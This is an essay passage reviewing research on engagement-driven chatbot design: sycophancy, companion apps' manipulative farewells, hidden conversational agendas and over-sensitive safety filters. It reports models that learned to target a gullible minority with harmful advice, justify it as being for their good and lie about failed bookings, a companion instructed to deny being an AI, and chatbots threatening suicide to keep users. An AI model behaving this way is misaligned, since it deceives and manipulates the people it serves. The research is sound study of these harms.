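Commercial pressure can also benefit users. ChatGPT often told people that they weren't broken and should take a breath, and some cancelled their subscriptions over it. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* attributes the milder tone of a new model in March 2026 to such complaints, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) says that the update directly reflects user feedback. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had by then moved to retire GPT-4o, effective 13 February 2026.

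### Models that learn whom to manipulate

Flattery is a fairly mild result of training on approval. In November 2024, some months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues described a worse one in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model.

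In one set of conversations, users told a therapist-like chatbot about a temptation such as taking drugs. Most approved of sound advice, but a gullible minority approved of encouragement to give in. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned during training to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while still giving everyone else proper advice. Its results on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from before training. When asked to write out its reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

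The obvious safeguards only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety training did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Removing harmful conversations helped more, but it could backfire. In one scenario, a chatbot had learned to lie about failed travel bookings. When harmful conversations were removed from its training data, it stopped lying but began to talk people out of travelling.

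The researchers described some of the users as gullible, which made the targets easy to spot, but they found similar results when they left that word out. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not that any operator's training has done so.

Later evidence from live products is much milder. The best-documented cases are Meta's "Bye! Sending Love!" and OpenAI's flattery. But both companies judged their A/B tests largely by averages, and an average over all users could rise while 2% of them were getting dangerous advice.

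### Memory, personas, messages and closing questions

Operators also influence conversations through features they build around the model. Many users value memory most, because a man who has explained his divorce once doesn't have to explain it again. Memory helps retention for the same reason, since he would have to start over with a rival's chatbot.

Memory can also make a chatbot more agreeable. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave models two weeks of real context from 38 users. Agreement rose most when the context was a memory profile, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy in models with a memory system than in models that read the old conversations, and traced much of it to the step where the system extracts what to remember.

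Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the message, raised unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so an operator can evidently keep it small. A profile of someone else made little difference. OpenAI says memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that the company has no evidence of a broad effect.

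Personas give users some control and a particular character to come back to. Over successive versions, Meta's models improved from following instructions 59.2% of the time to 84.8%, so people who write a character are now more likely to get the one they described. OpenAI let users choose a personality for ChatGPT after some of them complained that the safer GPT-5 was cold.

Unprompted messages affect retention most directly. A model that only answers cannot start a conversation, so the operator has to deliberately build this feature and decide when it runs. On the evening after his early start, the man might get a message at ten asking how it went. An operator could A/B test different times and wordings and keep whichever brought the most people back, without retraining the model. The same feature can also help people with their lives outside the app, as the reminders from Intuition Robotics'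 companion do.

Closing questions and teasers also encourage users to continue a conversation. TechRound reports that OpenAI released an update in mid-March 2026 to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" in ChatGPT, such as "You'll never believe…". Training a model on users' approval or on whether they return could produce such phrases, but so could training it on web pages, where they are common.

### Intent and foreseeability

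Chai and Meta state in their own papers that they meant to raise engagement. The sycophancy and the repeated farewells were unintended side effects. A commercial motive for the teasers and memory is plausible, but these studies and reports do not establish one.

It makes more sense to hold operators responsible for what they had reason to expect than for what they intended. One person chooses the measure, another collects the labels, and a third approves the version that wins the A/B test. Each can truthfully deny wanting to keep the man up, but he still loses sleep. Judging operators by intent also rewards them for not checking for sycophancy, since they can then say they didn't know about it.

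By April 2025 OpenAI had reason to expect trouble. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its staff debated emotional dependence on chatbots in 2020, when the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology. Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Others at OpenAI argued in the Replika debate that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. That is a good argument for letting people have a companion, but it doesn't justify training one on signals known to reward flattery.

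A standard based on foreseeability alone can also be too strict. With hundreds of millions of users, almost any change to a chatbot will foreseeably hurt someone, and an operator that had to prevent all such harm could release almost nothing. It is fairer to also consider what the operator could reasonably have done. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy before the launch, and it added such tests to its release process after the rollback. Chai would not have needed a test, because its label for continued conversation counted the final reply in every conversation as a failure.

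## Can users leave a conversation or relationship when they want to?

Users can close a chatbot app whenever they like, but many say goodbye first, as the man did at 23:30, and the chatbot can reply before they leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps reply to these goodbyes and whether the replies keep people talking.

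They first checked how often people say goodbye. They searched real conversations for 60 phrases such as "goodbye" and "ttyl" (talk to you later), and found at least one in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot. The share was about 12% both in 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a well-being companion, and in 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment. Longer conversations were more likely to contain a goodbye, and on some apps more than half of the longest ones did. This may be partly because a longer conversation has more places for one of the phrases to appear. A goodbye gives the operator notice that a user is about to leave, which a social network rarely gets.

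### Replies to a goodbye in six apps

The researchers then collected 200 replies from each of six popular companion apps to messages saying goodbye. GPT-4o, acting as the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
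|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
| Restraint | The chatbot grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

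The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. The average for these five apps is 37.4%. One version of the paper's abstract gives 43%, which does not match the app-by-app counts. Flourish, the sixth app, sent no manipulative replies, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

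Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose. Its result shows that a companion app can let users leave when they want to. It is weaker evidence that the corporate form is the reason, because Flourish is also a wellness app and, unlike the other five apps, sold no premium extras at the time.

Advertising does not explain the differences among the other five. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five. Chai's low rate is also surprising because it had trained a reward model to keep users writing. The choice of character may matter more. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a possessive character who grabs the user's arm may be playing the part people chose him for. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from training,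 developers' instructions or something else.

No real user took part in the audit, and the chats were short. The apps, including Character.AI, have also changed since.

The audit left out general-purpose assistants, but *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) describes a milder case in ChatGPT. A dark pattern is a design that steers users into acting against their own intentions for the operator's benefit. During long sessions, ChatGPT sometimes showed a pop-up suggesting a break. A large black button read "Keep chatting", while the option to stop was a line of small text that read "This was helpful". This layout made it easier to continue than to stop, though OpenAI could fairly answer that a company intent on maximizing engagement would not have suggested a break.

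### What a manipulative farewell achieves

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues ran three online experiments with more than 3,300 American adults in total. In the first, 1,161 people talked for fifteen minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers built on GPT-4. A message then told them the required time was over and asked them to send one of three ready-made goodbyes. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics from the audit. Participants could then click a button to leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

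In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a single goodbye and the reply to it, then rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table combines the two sets of results.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
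| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

News reports often repeat the finding that manipulation increases engagement "up to 14 times". That figure compares the number of messages people sent after the most effective reply ("But before you go, I want to say one more thing") with the number they sent after the neutral one. The ratio is so large because the neutral group sent an average of only 0.23 messages, which means that at least 77% of them wrote nothing more. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic gained about three and a half messages and 82 seconds, and the others gained between 26 and 47 seconds. Anyone who wanted to know what else Jessie had to say also had to write back.

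Questionnaire answers suggested that people stayed out of curiosity or anger. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five tactics but not the extra time, which suggests that people wrote back briefly to object. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of these effects.

The second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the "one more thing" reply with a neutral one. The "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Participants expected to enjoy further conversation about equally after either reply, at roughly 57 on a 100-point scale. So the "one more thing" reply made people more curious without making further conversation more appealing, but that doesn't mean they disliked staying.

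The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One of them reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough". They knew Jessie was software. Michal Luria, who co-wrote the dark patterns report, says in Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that very few users are unaware of this, but that knowing it doesn't change how they respond.

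One weakness of the experiment is that participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so many may not have been in a hurry to leave. Someone who needs to go to bed may resist the tactic better, but may resist it less well if it comes from a companion they have confided in for a year. Nobody has yet tested how people respond to the same tactic night after night.

### When a firm would still profit

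Extra messages are worth little to an operator if the tactic that produces them drives users away. The free user from the earlier advertising example earned the operator half a cent per reply, or $3 a month. If 5% of such users leave each month, the operator can expect to earn $60 from her in total. Suppose she says goodbye every evening and the "one more thing" reply adds 3.4 messages each time. The operator then earns another 50 cents a month, and its total earnings from her rise as long as monthly churn stays below about 5.8%. Pleading with her ("I need you!") adds only 0.7 messages, worth about 10 cents a month, so the operator loses money once churn passes about 5.2%. With a subscriber, the "one more thing" reply costs about a dollar a month in computing, so it is profitable only if it makes her more likely to renew.

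These calculations assume that the tactic never wears off, which favors the operator. They still show that a firm would do best with tactics that keep people in the conversation without annoying them. The experiments suggest that such tactics exist. Restraint, neglect and pressure to respond all raised people's intention to quit, but fear of missing out and premature exit did not. Participants rated all five as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they didn't hold the two mildest against the company.

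Stated intentions are a rough guide, because participants were judging a fictional app from one exchange, and even after the neutral reply they rated their intention to quit at 46 out of 100. What an operator learns from its own users depends on how long it tracks them. Chai's tests lasted twelve hours, which was long enough to count extra messages but too short to see who left the following month. An operator that also tracked retention would probably drop the begging and keep the curiosity hook. De Freitas, who warns regulators about this, also advised firms in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) to reconsider these tactics, or at least to consider "only using some of them rather than others".

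Users have some defence against manipulation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a talk on the same research, De Freitas (2026) reported that curiosity is less likely to make people stay when they perceive manipulative intent.

### Relationships that are hard to end

Leaving a relationship takes more than getting past one reply. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were 18 to 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Six of the 16 relationships were with general-purpose assistants, including ChatGPT. By the time of the study, six of the 16 had ended.

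Chen and Hiniker use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for interface designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. They group their findings under three headings.

The first is manufactured intimacy, in which the chatbot makes the relationship seem closer or more real than the user had made it. One woman asked for an essay and found a note at the end thanking "my human partner". When she asked what it meant, the chatbot asked whether she would be willing to be its partner, and they became a couple. Another woman decided to delete her companion after her exams because she no longer needed its support, but its emotional farewell made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again several years later, it told her it had missed her.

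Users also came to feel responsible for the chatbot, a pattern Chen and Hiniker call co-dependency. When a student mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion answered that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another participant had to swear every morning that she loved her companion. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, adds an example similar to the good-night case, in which a user worried about missing a nine o'clock curfew and the companion replied that "just a few more minutes won't hurt".

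The third heading, violated boundaries, covers the worst behaviour. A woman on Character.AI was tired of a companion that insulted her and objected to her clothes. When she tried to break up, it wrote, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." When another woman visited her human boyfriend, she received notifications asking why she was with him. A third said her companion would pick fights and block her, and that she used up her free messages winning it back and then had to pay.

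Of these cases, only the last has a visible link to revenue. The suicide threat probably lost the operator a customer, since the woman left and is now afraid to try another AI relationship. Another user had written that character, basing it on a mentally ill figure from a book the woman didn't know. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions "are designed to hold on tightly to their users", but they studied what chatbots wrote, not how operators built them. Hiniker and colleagues suggest how an operator could make money from each pattern, but many of these suggestions are conjecture, and their paper draws partly on the same interviews.

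The study had 16 participants, some of whom had already posted publicly about their relationships, so it cannot show how common any of this is. Some participants also welcomed the behaviour that worried the researchers. One sent her companion a photo when she felt lonely while travelling, and it recommended a nearby restaurant where it claimed to have eaten. She knew the story was invented, but it still made her feel less alone.

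### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

De Freitas and colleagues count a reply as emotional manipulation if it appeals to a specific emotion, follows a clear signal that the user intends to leave, and is an attempt to override that intention by exploiting emotional vulnerability. The last condition is hard to apply because "You're leaving already?" might be an attempt to override the user's decision or a pleasantry.

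The philosopher Michael Klenk offers a clearer criterion, on which manipulation is a kind of carelessness. Someone who persuades you chooses words that show you a reason, while a manipulator chooses words that work and doesn't care whether they show you one. This criterion can apply to chatbots even if nobody intends to deceive, because an operator that selects replies by whether users keep writing is choosing them for their effect. It is also relevant to self-determination because it concerns whether the user was given a reason.

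Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence. Their definition covers the curiosity hook but perhaps not open begging, and it seems odd to say that a chatbot isn't manipulative because its begging is obvious.

Klenk's criterion distinguishes among the replies the man might get at 23:30. If the chatbot reminds him that he meant to set an alarm, it gives him a reason of his own, even if he stays another minute to do it. "Please don't leave, I need you!" gives him no such reason. Even someone who thinks chatbots may have feelings has little ground for believing that this one will wait for him until morning, since the model normally computes nothing for him between messages. Whether "One more thing" gives him a reason depends on whether the chatbot has something to add. If it does, it could include that with the good night and let him decide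 whether to stay. Holding it back denies him the information he needs to make that decision.

The question about his colleague is harder to judge, because he may well want to talk about it. On this criterion, the judgment depends on why the operator kept such questions. The operator was paying attention to users' reasons if it kept the questions because users said the next day that they were glad to have been asked, but it was careless if it kept them because users wrote back, even on nights when he enjoys the conversation.

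So a manipulative reply can still help someone, and plenty of ordinary advertising is also manipulative in this sense. How serious the manipulation is depends on how much it harms the user, and losing a minute is much less serious than a threat of suicide.

Even if every "premature exit" reply in the audit were mere politeness, about 25% of the five apps' replies would still count as manipulative.

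### Human friends ask people to stay too

The most natural defence of these replies is that friends do the same. De Freitas himself told the Harvard Gazette that people may say goodbye "like 10 times before leaving". A chatbot trained on human conversation is likely to imitate this, and one that showed no reluctance to end a conversation might seem cold. Users who want a companion that says it misses them have some claim to one.

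But when a friend asks the man to stay, her wish gives him a reason to, because she will enjoy the evening less without him. She also has to get up in the morning, so she won't keep asking. And she hasn't tested different wordings on thousands of other guests to find out which works best.

The comparison with human partners also counts against the worst replies. Threatening suicide to stop a partner from leaving is controlling, and nobody defends it as normal between partners. After the Jessie experiment, some participants wrote on Reddit that the farewell reminded them of former friends or an abusive ex.

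Role-play is the hardest case for the critics. A user who picks a jealous character has asked for jealousy, and the character grabbing her arm may be part of the story she wanted. But she needs to be able to step out of the story, and two of the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed could not. Both told their companions to stop turning conversations towards sex. One companion argued that sexuality was part of its nature, and the other apologised but then started again.

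## How does engagement-driven design limit what users can say and hear?

Suppose the man who said good night at 23:30 stays after all and tells the chatbot about the fight with his sister. Four things can then limit what he can say and hear. The chatbot may agree with whatever he says, or it may steer the conversation toward a goal he doesn't know about. A safety filter may interrupt when he raises certain subjects, and the chatbot may suggest something because someone paid for the suggestion. Researchers have tested the first far more thoroughly than the others.

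### Constant validation

Chatbots take the user's side much more often than people do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than humans did. The figure is best read as percentage points, because the human rate in one of the datasets was zero. On ordinary requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, which puts the models at about 87%.

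The zero comes from how the researchers chose that dataset. They took 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their part in a quarrel, all by people the forum had found in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they allowed the models to give only a verdict, so the test shows which side a model takes but little about the advice it would give.

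Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects of such agreement. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read one reply, which either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows how much participants who received sycophantic responses differed from the others on seven-point scales.

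| Experiment | Participants | How right they felt | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The live chat was closest to real use and had the smallest effects. In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote to the other person. 75% of those who had read that they were wrong apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic reply.

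The most direct evidence on what users hear comes from an exploratory analysis, which found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Readers trusted replies labelled as AI-written less than replies they believed a person had written, but both swayed them equally.

Participants rated sycophantic replies as better and said they were more likely to come back for similar advice (13% more likely in the live chat). OpenAI's flattering update had also done better on user approval and return visits.

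An important weakness of the experiments is that they compare agreement with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because readers often took neutral replies as agreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include one, a chatbot that set out several perspectives without taking sides. In a test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other party more than a neutral one did, or make them worse at seeing the other side. Blame is a different measure from willingness to apologise, so both results can be right. But some of the effect in the table may well come from the criticism.

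Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and left them overconfident, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that a single conversation can make political views more extreme. In Ibrahim and colleagues' own study of personal problems, however, users of the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one, and they didn't rate themselves more highly relative to the average person.

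### Three weeks of agreement

A chatbot's flattery in one conversation matters less if a friend corrects it the next day. To study the effects over a longer period, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

By the end of the study, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. They spent no less time with other people, but they rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory, but lower satisfaction is still worrying for a product that people use against loneliness. Unlike most AI companions, the chatbots in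 the study kept no memory between sessions, so the results may understate the effect of a chatbot that remembers.

A separate experiment with 592 people suggests how satisfaction might fall. After one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, participants expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through. Both effects were small, but someone who feels they have finished discussing a subject has less reason to raise it with a person who might disagree.

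When 500 people tried all three chatbot styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

### Steering that users cannot see

A chatbot also shapes a conversation by choosing the topic. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion called Day and had 22 adults (average age 24) chat with it for about a month.

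Before each session, one model read the user's whole chat history and wrote a psychological profile, a list of memories and a set of goals. A second model, with this material in its instructions, wrote the replies of Day, the AI that participants talked to. On some dates Day was instructed to dig into a subject and keep returning to it, and on others to get bored and move on. One goal was to understand the roots of a user's guilt and how it affected their relationships. Participants had agreed to talk to an AI that imitated a human, but they did not know about the goals. Day was also instructed to present itself as human, and when one woman asked how an AI could eat pizza, it denied being an AI.

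During an interview, participants first reread their own chats and pointed out what struck them, then read excerpts from other people's chats. Finally, the researchers showed them the profile, memories and goals behind their own chats.

Half of the participants (11 of 22) said that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mostly because of its persistent questions. A literature student described being "dragged" along when Day returned to the subject of law school, which she had tried to leave. But participants found it easier to sense an agenda than to identify it. One believed that Day had learned to respect a wish not to go deeper, then discovered that this version of Day never went deep with anyone.

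The reveal changed how all 22 participants saw their conversations. The literature student now thought Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". Another participant felt no more need to understand Day than a vacuum cleaner, and a third would rather not have known, fearing they would now look for hooks in every reply. Twelve wanted to set limits themselves, for example by telling Day to "stop digging so deep on days I'm tired".

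Steering the conversation can also help users, and a good friend might do it too. One woman said that ChatGPT simply agreed with her while she spiralled, whereas Day redirected her train of thought by changing the subject.

Yun and colleagues' study suggests that users would have trouble working out a commercial goal from the conversation alone. Participants misread the chatbot, Day, even though they had a month with it and many deliberately tested it. The researchers set Day's goals for research, so the study can't show which goals companies choose.

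### Filters and interruptions

Safety filters limit conversation more openly, because the user can see that something has changed. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions and general-purpose assistants in November 2025. Some counted safety features among the harms they had suffered.

One user, who had filed a disability complaint against OpenAI, described a safety system taking over mid-conversation. The tone changed, and a blue badge appeared at the bottom. "I felt stigmatized just for having a feeling," the user said, comparing the experience to a punishment. Another user reported that filters reacted to harmless talk about female sexual health.

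Much of the objection was to how the AI intervened. One user preferred Gemini's fixed disclaimers, which gave medical and legal warnings without changing the tone of the conversation. Another accepted intervention over suicide or paedophilia but not guardrails that "basically neuter the personality of the AI".

Weak filters drove people away too. One user wanted a companion on the app Nomi.AI as a mirror for processing emotions, but it kept bringing up a sexual fetish despite the user's corrections. The user deleted it after two or three weeks. Another user had lasting nightmares after companions brought up sexual violence without warning. Removing filters would make it harder for such users to talk about what they came to discuss.

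Eom and colleagues recruited from Reddit communities devoted to AI companionship, so they heard from people committed enough to stay. Their twenty interviews can't show how often filters misfire or how many people the filters have helped.

### Why liability narrows speech

Interrupting users can reduce engagement, since a user who feels punished may leave, but operators have other reasons to do it. Families can sue over conversations that preceded a suicide, as several did with Character.AI. Hardly anyone can sue because a filter ended a useful conversation, and few newspapers would report it. Operators therefore have a reason to make filters too sensitive, since users bear most of the harm when a filter misfires.

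Real danger is rare, which adds to the problem. Suppose one in a thousand conversations about sadness involves someone at risk, and a filter catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it will rightly interrupt 90 people and wrongly interrupt about 2,000, so more than 95% of the people it interrupts will be in no danger.

Reaching the 90 may well justify the interruption, but that depends on how it affects the other 2,000. A helpline number beneath an otherwise normal reply does them almost no harm, but a sudden change of tone may teach them not to mention sadness again, even on a night when they are at risk.

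Protecting the brand can have a similar effect. Few companies want their name in a screenshot of a disturbing conversation, and few advertisers want their ads beside one. OpenAI keeps ads away from mental health topics, which protects users but also means that conversations on those topics cost the company money without bringing in ad revenue. This creates an incentive to discourage those conversations, though it is not evidence that OpenAI does so.

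Several users interviewed by Eom and colleagues believed that guardrails exist more to limit liability or keep up appearances than to protect users' well-being. One pointed out that a refused request often went through on the fifth attempt, and concluded that developers must know this. They may, but reliable filters are also hard to build.

Designing for engagement rewards an AI for agreeing with users about whatever they bring up, while concern about liability makes some subjects hard to bring up at all. If an operator responds to both, a man who describes a fight with his sister may hear that he was right, then get a scripted warning when he says the fight has left him feeling hopeless.

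### Paid suggestions in a private conversation

People act on what a friendly chatbot suggests. Twelve of Day's 22 users did so, and one went to a bookshop with his girlfriend because Day had proposed it. No bookshop had paid for that suggestion, but if one had, the wording could have been the same, and he would have judged it as he would a friend's idea unless it was labelled as paid. Erickson's mock-ups and the shopping tests described earlier show that models can produce such suggestions when instructed to.

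Labels may help less than one would hope. In one experiment, readers who knew that a reply was AI-written trusted the source less but followed the reply anyway. A "sponsored" label may work better than an authorship label because it gives people a specific reason for doubt.

Advertising could also affect what users say, if they hold back because the AI's operator profits from what they reveal. There is little evidence on this. Eight of Day's users limited what they disclosed, and one explained that "the Internet would judge me", but the study's organisers had told them that others might read along. One of the companion users, who had studied computer science, sometimes saw ads related to something they had just told the AI. Others considered their privacy already lost and carried on, and two ran models on their own computers. An operator could settle the question with an A/B test comparing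 how much people confide with and without ads on the screen.

### Speech aimed at understanding and speech aimed at an effect

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished communicative action, in which people talk to reach an understanding, from strategic action, in which a speaker chooses words as a means to an end. In communicative action, speakers implicitly claim that what they say is true, that it is right by shared norms and that they mean it, and listeners can challenge any of these claims. Habermas feared that markets and bureaucracies would "colonise" the lifeworld, the shared everyday world that people maintain by talking to each other.

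Martineau, Berlinski and Rowe (2026) argue in *ChatGPT, a colonialist agent of lifeworlds*, a short summary of their journal article, that conversation with a chatbot can only be instrumental. This is because a chatbot, in their view, produces probable sentences without understanding them, can't be sincere, and doesn't know the basis of its own judgements. They argue that as such conversations spread, people find non-instrumental conversation harder and democracy has less room for real discussion. Their example is a chatbot romantic partner that the user can tailor to taste. They would restrict chatbots to clearly defined practical tasks.

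The argument is too quick to draw conclusions about the conversation from the nature of the chatbot. Even if the chatbot understands nothing, the man may be trying to understand his quarrel by putting it into words, as people do in diaries. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026) starts from the same philosophy but is more careful. In Monti's view, chatbots give communicative performances without being communicative agents, since they share no lifeworld with the user and can't question the rules their developers impose. But something that isn't an agent can hardly act strategically either, so on that view the chatbot is trying neither to understand the man nor to manipulate him.

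Habermas's distinction fits the operator much better. Chai showed users whichever draft scored highest for keeping them writing, so it chose words for their effect, while users read them as a friendly answer. Habermas called this concealed strategic action, in which one side pursues an effect while the other believes both are seeking an understanding. Day's hidden goals come close to this, even though nobody made money from them. An operator that chose replies for being true and useful, and told users so, would largely avoid this criticism. Martineau and colleagues would still object to its chatbot, so their argument is not really about revenue.

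Monti also attributes much of the danger to whoever controls the wording. Monti argues that filtering certain opinions or styles of expression is a form of domination, because the people affected have no say in it. The term comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who used it to mean the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in another person's choices. The user with the blue badge, who felt "not in control of something I pay the model for", made much the same complaint.

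Monti also worries about the words people use to judge their own lives. If a chatbot keeps describing the man's silence towards his sister as "protecting your peace", he may adopt the phrase and stop asking himself whether he is sulking. Monti presents this as a risk and doesn't measure it. One of Day's users picked up the chatbot's exclamation marks, but copying punctuation is a much smaller change than adopting values. The small drop in social satisfaction over three weeks gives only slight support so far to the claim that people are losing the ability to talk to each other.

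### What people tell a chatbot and nobody else

The Elon survey found that many people tell a chatbot things they would not tell anyone else. Four of Day's 22 users said they could open up because it did not judge them. One told it about her relationship, which she kept from her friends so they wouldn't think badly of her. Another told it how she had been bullied and said, "My family would judge me."

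The chatbot let these users speak more freely, and human company does not always offer more freedom than a chatbot does. One of the companion users posted a screenshot of a chat online and received death and rape threats. Critics who want such users to talk to people instead should consider how people have treated them.

Users' openness depends on trust that the operator may not deserve. The woman who told Day about her relationship said that Day could take her secrets "to the grave", but the researchers kept the chats and showed anonymised excerpts from some of them to other participants, as the consent terms allowed. A new owner may soon hold the chats of Character.AI's adult users.

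Users can also speak freely without hearing anything new in return. The two need not conflict, because a listener can withhold judgement without agreeing, although operators could argue that people confide in a chatbot precisely when it doesn't criticise them. In the three-week study, people who talked to the neutral chatbot also felt increasingly understood, though less so than those with the sycophantic one. Two of the companion users found the constant flattery unhelpful and got criticism from their chatbots only when they explicitly asked for it.

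## Who decides whether an attachment to a chatbot may continue?

People who tell a chatbot what they tell nobody else have a lot to lose if it changes or disappears. They can end the attachment by deleting the app or losing interest, but whether it can continue also depends on the operator, which can change or withdraw the chatbot, and on the state, which can restrict what operators offer. The user, the operator and the state may all care about the user's good and still disagree about what it is.

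### The operator's power over the relationship

Lange calls the operator's share of this power "unilateral relationship revision power". An operator has it when it can rewrite how a chatbot treats someone, and that person can't hold the operator to account because it acts from outside the conversation. Whoever buys an app also acquires this power, as the winning bidder for Character.AI will if the court approves the sale.

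Lange starts from what people expect of personal relationships, such as commitment, safety in confiding, and a chance to make up after a quarrel. These expectations presuppose that each person's words and actions are their own, that no outsider controls how either behaves, and that no outsider can replace one of them while the relationship continues. A relationship with a chatbot meets none of these conditions, while friendships normally meet them all. So does a nanny's relationship with a child, because the parents can set her hours or dismiss her but can't change her temperament.

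Suppose a financial advice firm gives its staff scripts for winning clients' trust, and clients come to depend on their advisers. Because the firm set out to produce that trust, it can't defend itself by saying that the clients chose to trust it or by pointing to a disclaimer in the contract. Lange thinks something is still wrong even if the firm gives notice of changes and compensates clients fairly, because it continues to invite personal reliance that it has the power to break.

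By the same reasoning, Lange holds that it is "pro tanto" wrong to design a chatbot that invites the expectations of a personal relationship while the operator keeps the power to change that relationship. This means that there is a weighty reason against such a design, but other reasons can outweigh it.

The argument does not apply to ordinary software, because nobody expects a spreadsheet to be committed to them, even if an update disrupts their work. It does not apply to novels either. A novelist has complete control over a character, but the character doesn't remember the reader's divorce and ask how she is coping. The argument also does not apply to a companion that a user runs and controls on her own computer, because no outsider can revise it.

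Suppose a woman's chatbot companion has asked about her health for months, and then an update makes it stop. Its concern never committed anyone to anything, which Lange calls normative hollowing. The company controls what she confided but isn't accountable to her in the conversation (displaced vulnerability). If she feels betrayed, she can't reconcile with whoever is responsible, because the chatbot didn't make the change (structural irreconcilability).

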